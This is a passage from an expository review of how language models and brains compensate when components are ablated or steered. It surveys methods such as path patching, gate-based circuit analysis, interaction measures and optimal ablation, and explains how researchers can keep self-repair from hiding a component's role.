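A model has more ways to recover when it writes a longer answer, because what it has already written becomes part of its input. Suppose someone asks which river runs through Mozart's birthplace. To answer in one word, a model might have to represent "Salzburg" internally and then use it to find "Salzach" in later layers. If an ablation stops the later layers from using that result, the answer may be wrong. But if the model first writes "Mozart was born in Salzburg", the next pass has "Salzburg" in its input.

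The ablation still applies to every forward pass, so writing out the steps helps only if the model can do each one separately. For example, it cannot help a model that can no longer retrieve Mozart's birthplace.

Researchers could measure this effect by ablating the same component when the model answers immediately and when it reasons in writing first. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% in the first case, but only from 90% to 85% in the second. Written reasoning has then reduced the loss from 40 points to 5. This would not prove that the ablated model changed its strategy, because the intact model may also write "Salzburg" before it answers and so not need the internal step either. The evidence for substitution would be stronger if the ablated model wrote out steps that the intact model usually skips.

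Researchers could then test whether the model uses what it has written by changing "Salzburg" to "Vienna" in the text. A model that relies on the written step should answer "Danube", while one that still works out the birthplace internally may answer "Salzach". Intact models may sometimes follow the false text too, so the test should measure how much more often the ablated model does.

### A model that starts again

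Models can sometimes recover partway through an answer while the disturbance continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed five models by activation steering, which adds a signal to the residual stream instead of removing a component. At every token the model generated, they changed the stream $x$ at one layer to

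$$x + b\,w$$

where $w$ is a direction associated with some topic and $b$ is the strength of the steering. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, called latents, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

The prompts were 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, and the steering pushed the model towards an unrelated topic. Another language model divided each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, then scored each attempt out of 100. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each topic until first attempts averaged about 30. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92.

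In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, though it still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

The 70-billion-parameter model started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. None of the models started again in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues tested only two model families, so they could not tell whether the difference came from size, design or training.

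These figures are better evidence that the large model restarts than that its corrections work well. About half of its restarts improved the score, roughly what one would expect from two unrelated attempts of equal average quality. But without a restart, the model would not have made a second attempt. The 3.8% figure also excludes any answer that drifted back to the question with no explicit acknowledgment in the text.

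McKenzie and colleagues looked for the cause by pairing the model's unsteered answers with the wrong questions. They found 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs, although only about half were more active when the answer was off topic. They then removed all 26 while steering the model. In another test, they kept the latents and instructed the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic.

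| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with a restart | Answers that improved after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing random latents with similar activity did not reduce the rate of improvement, which was 4.2%. The 26 latents therefore seem to contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happened without them. McKenzie and colleagues used the same 38 prompts to find and test the latents, which may exaggerate their effect. The instruction made restarts much more common without making each one more likely to succeed. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had a similar result.

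McKenzie and colleagues interpret the restarts as a sign that the model monitors its own consistency. The model might detect the steering in its activations, or only that its text does not answer the question. The 26 latents can respond to the text alone, because the researchers found them without any steering. Researchers could test whether the text is enough to trigger a restart by putting the off-topic opening into an answer, turning the steering off and measuring how often the model starts again.

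Unlike self-repair in a single pass, this recovery leaves the off-topic words in place and adds more text. A researcher who scored only the last attempt would miss the earlier failure.

### Is learning from context relearning?

A model can also improve at a task after reading examples of it, with its weights unchanged. An ablated model that reads ten solved problems might do better on the eleventh, as an injured animal might after ten practice trials. The model's improvement would be learning in the ordinary sense but still count as fast compensation, even if it took thousands of tokens.

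One objection is that the context behaves like temporary weights. Each attention head computes new values from the earlier tokens, and these affect how the model responds to the next token, much as a strengthened synapse affects how a neuron responds to its next input. But the model computes all these values from the text, so if the researcher deletes the ten examples, the improvement they caused disappears.

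Saved notes make the distinction less clear in practice. If an ablated model writes down a method that works, and a program saves the note and shows it to the model at the start of every later conversation, the recovery could last for months. The model's weights would still be frozen, but the model and its notes together would have stored something new, much as a patient with memory loss can rely on a diary.

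Separate runs of a frozen model are independent, but within one conversation, earlier questions and answers remain in the input and can change later answers. Ablating an attention head halfway through a conversation may therefore give a different result from ablating it at the start of a new one.

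## How can an experiment keep compensation from hiding a component's role?

If ablating a component has little effect, the component may do little, or something else may have made up for its loss. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing when to measure, which other parts can respond, how many parts to remove and what to replace them with. Most of these precautions create new problems.

### Measure before the effect fades

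The simplest precaution in a brain experiment is to analyse the first trials separately. Two earlier groups had silenced LIP with muscimol; one found a very small bias and the other found none. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex and followed the bias through each session. Their first analysis used only the first 100 trials of each monkey's first session, and all four monkeys had a clear bias.

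Averaging over a whole session could have hidden the bias. If the bias were 20 percentage points in the first 100 trials, then 15, 10 and 5 points in the next three blocks of 100, and zero in the last 600, the session average would be only 5 points.

Using only early trials makes the estimate less precise, because the standard error from 100 trials is about three times as large as from 1,000. Each animal also has only one first session, and later sessions may already include lasting compensation. Even early trials can't reveal compensation that finishes within a single trial. To detect it, researchers have to vary how much time the brain has to respond in each trial, as Fetsch and colleagues did with their moving dots.

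A transformer has no early trials, because later layers respond within the same forward pass. Researchers have to prevent that response instead.

### Hold the rest of the network still

Researchers can record every value in an intact run, ablate a head in a second run, and overwrite the outputs of later components with the recorded values. The measured effect depends on which outputs they overwrite.

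Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the margin for the right answer. A later head, the relay, reads the first head's output and adds 0.4 because of it. A backup adds 0.2 in the intact model but 0.8 when the first head is missing. Everything else adds 1.4, so the intact margin is 3.0.

| Experiment | Margin | Drop | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head and hold everything later fixed | 2.0 | 1.0 | How much does the head itself add? |
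| Ablate the head and let everything respond | 2.2 | 0.8 | How much does the model lose without it? |
| Ablate the head and hold only the backup fixed | 1.6 | 1.4 | How much depends on the head if the backup cannot step in? |
| Change only what the relay receives from the head | 2.6 | 0.4 | How much does the head contribute through the relay? |

The drop of 1.0 is the head's direct effect and the drop of 0.8 is its total effect, so the usual measure of self-repair is the difference, 0.2. But the backup made up 0.6, and the loss of the relay's contribution cancelled 0.4 of that.

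The last experiment in the table uses path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace GPT-2's name circuit. They ran the model on a normal sentence but took one head's output from a version with three unrelated names, and sent this output only along chosen paths. MLP layers on those paths could respond to the change, but other heads could not. When the path led directly to the logits, only a few late heads had a large effect, including the three name movers and two heads that lower the right name's logit.

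They then changed only the signal that directs where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. In this step, the heads after the name movers could respond, so backup heads may have hidden part of the effect.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to test claims about any set of paths. They copy each component once for every path that uses it, so that each path can have its own input. The paths claimed to matter receive the original text, and the others receive different text. If the claim is right, the output should hardly change.

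They tested the standard account of induction in a small transformer with two attention layers. On this account, a previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head uses the mark to find what to copy. A score of 0% meant the account did no better than assuming the model's two induction heads do nothing, and 100% meant it perfectly matched the model's loss on every token. The simplest version scored 28.2%. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, which pass on information about the same few tokens, raised the score to 48.6%. The induction heads evidently relied on much more than the standard account includes.

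The number of possible paths grows quickly because a signal can pass through or bypass each layer. GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers give nearly 17 million paths, even before counting separate heads or positions in the text. Average loss can also mislead, because it may hardly change if a wrong account makes predictions better on some texts and worse on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore compare the losses token by token.

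Holding components fixed also puts the network in an inconsistent state. In the first experiment in the table, the relay still passes on a signal from a head that no longer sends one. The equivalent in a brain would be to keep every downstream neuron at the firing rate it would have had without the silencing, which nobody can do.

### Remove both candidates

If either of two parts can do a job, removing both should reveal their role, as silencing both hemispheres did for the motor plan in mice. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to describe how a component depends on its inputs. In an AND gate, the component works only if it has all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately and the effects add up.

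Researchers can test a single input by removing it from a normal run (noising) or by restoring only that input in a run on altered text that lacks the relevant signals (denoising). The table shows the effects for a component with two inputs, where 1 is the component's full effect on the output.

| Gate | Remove one input | Restore one input | Remove both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
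| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Removing one input misses an OR gate because the other input still works. Restoring one input reveals the OR gate but misses an AND gate. A search that removes inputs one at a time, and permanently discards any that seem unnecessary, will find only one of an OR gate's two inputs. It discards the first input it tries, which makes the second essential, so the input it finds depends only on the order of the search.

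Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small with the indirect object task. They classed a connection as AND if only removal found it, OR if only restoration found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times per component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The sorting method partly explains the effects of single removals, but not those of double removals. Almost all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

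This approach needs just two searches, but the labels are reliable only if both searches keep about the same number of connections. If the removal search keeps many more, it will mislabel some ADDER connections as AND. The combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than ordinary ones, but deleting them does more damage, so they leave out less of what the model can use.

The choice of scale can also make components look redundant. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a 4-logit lead, and two heads each contribute 1 of those logits. Accuracy is 98.2% with both heads, 95.3% with one and 88.1% with neither. Removing each head separately lowers accuracy by a total of 5.9 percentage points, but removing both together lowers it by 10.1. The larger joint loss looks like redundancy, although the heads' contributions in logits simply add. The same thing can happen with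 animals that make few errors before an inactivation.

The work of testing combinations also grows steeply with their size. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method avoids this search, but researchers must first identify the main heads. In animals, every extra combination needs more injections and sessions, and the animals may learn between sessions.

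### Interactions hidden in a single patch

Even when researchers change only one component, the result depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence with four runs. Let $Y$ be the margin for the right answer, $a$ the normal text and $a'$ the altered text. The component's output is $M$ on the normal text and $M'$ on the altered text. The interaction is

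$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a) - Y(a, M')\big] - \big[Y(a', M) - Y(a')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing the component's normal output, and the second is the effect of restoring it. In the gate example, INT for one input is −1 in the OR gate, +1 in the AND gate and 0 in the ADDER gate.

They measured this for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sentences that each had a partner with three unrelated names. Restoring one of the name movers raised the margin by 2.575 logits, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281. This head ranked 1st by restoration and 12th by removal. The four backups that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by removal.

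Restoration misses some heads that removal identifies. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration. These heads help detect a repeated name, which is useful only when other heads can act on that information.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the normal and altered texts produce similar activations, and zero if everything after the component is linear. When they altered the sentences only by swapping the two names, the rankings of components by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.919. The correlation was 0.509 with three unrelated names, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

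But a smaller interaction does not make an experiment better. When the experiment used swapped names, all four induction heads ranked outside the top 26 by the effect of removing them, although one of them ranked second when it used unrelated names.

Groups of heads also interact. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68 logits, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads in the documented circuit. The heads outside the circuit raised the margin by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but shifted it by 1.08 towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated. An experiment that tested them in only one of these conditions would miss this reversal.

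Knowing that a head interacts with another component also doesn't tell us which component that is. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another documented backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were missing. Gong and colleagues found that the backups become more important on average, but a few heads may account for much of that increase.

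A full account would require ablating every subset of heads. The 26 heads in the circuit alone have about 67 million possible interactions among two or more. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider an exact search intractable for modern models, and recommend measuring interactions to find out when conclusions from single components are unreliable.

### What to put in a component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways an ablation can harm a model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later components process the text as if it were a different one or respond in ways they never did in training.

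Suppose a head outputs 6 when the answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John", and a later component subtracts 5 to get +1 or −1. Replacing the head's output with zero gives −5, a signal for "John" five times as strong as any real text produces. Replacing it with the average output, 5, gives 0, which favours neither name. Replacing it with the head's output on another sentence, chosen at random, gives +1 or −1, which will often favour the wrong name.

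Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm across the task. They start from the average output and adjust it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They compared this with other methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, using the indirect object task.

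| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with matched-text ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on a random other sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Output on a matched sentence with different names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a typical component's output with zero did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant. Neither value contains information about the particular sentence, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. Taking the replacement value from a matched sentence avoids much of this problem, but researchers have to design a matched sentence for each task, and some tasks have no suitable match.

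Optimal ablation can make an important component with a good backup look unimportant, which is a drawback when the aim is to detect compensation. It replaces the component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, and this may be the constant that lets the backup take over most completely. It therefore measures how well the model could perform without the component. It is also harder to use in a circuit search, because the best constants change with every set of components the search considers.

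Alternatively, researchers can test several values and see how the response changes. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale does this for a signal that differs between two matched texts.

### States that no input produces

Values that are normal separately can form a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the origin.

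Such a state is harmless if later weights ignore the difference. But it can also activate a part of the network that does nothing on natural inputs. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a small network answers "class A" if any of three units fires. The third unit's output is

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The natural inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is silent for all four. To test what distinguishes the classes, a researcher adds the average difference between them, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit outputs 0.5 and the other two stay silent. The network outputs "class A", as the researcher expected, but through a unit that plays no part in classifying the natural class A inputs.

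An ablation could create apparent compensation the same way. To test for this, researchers can check whether the components that respond after the ablation ever do the same job on ordinary text. GPT-2's backup heads pass this check, since they sometimes copy names when nothing has been ablated.

Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation to keep the model closer to its normal states. But path patching combines values from different texts, so it may still put the model in an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues trained one type of intervention to stay closer to natural activations. In an artificial test, this reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell which departures from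 natural activations are harmful.

### Off-target effects in brains

Silencing a brain area can also cause failures unrelated to the area's job by disturbing other areas that receive its signals. For example, when Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif in zebra finches with muscimol, the birds sang badly, probably because the song area HVC had lost excitation it normally needs. Later parts of a transformer may similarly rely on a head's average output.

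The comparison is loose, because researchers can replace a head's output with its average but cannot easily supply HVC with its usual excitation after silencing Nif. HVC also adjusted within days, which a frozen network cannot do.

Off-target effects also make early trials harder to interpret. Testing early leaves less time for another area to take over, but also less time for a disturbed area to recover. If a deficit fades, early trials alone can't show which of these happened. Recording from the other areas during the silencing, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC, can help distinguish the two.

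### Does imperfect repair change which components a search finds?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is often a smaller problem for circuit searches than it seems. A search only has to separate the components that belong in the circuit from those that don't, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose three heads have effects of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.01 logits, and the search keeps any head above 0.05. If the model compensates for 70% of each loss, the measured effects are 0.3, 0.18 and 0.003, so the search still keeps the first two heads.

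The argument fails when repair is complete or when the model overcompensates, which Rushing and Nanda say may happen on narrow tasks or with particular tools. It can also fail for borderline components if the model compensates for some more than others. With the same threshold, a head with an effect of 0.10 and 70% repair would fall below the cutoff, while one with an effect of 0.06 and no repair would stay above it.

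In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' rankings, the name mover that fell from first to twelfth would still be in a circuit of 26 heads, but at least one of the four similar backups would not. Leaving out a backup may matter little for explaining how the intact model finds "Mary". It matters more to someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because removing only the main heads leaves most of that behaviour in place.
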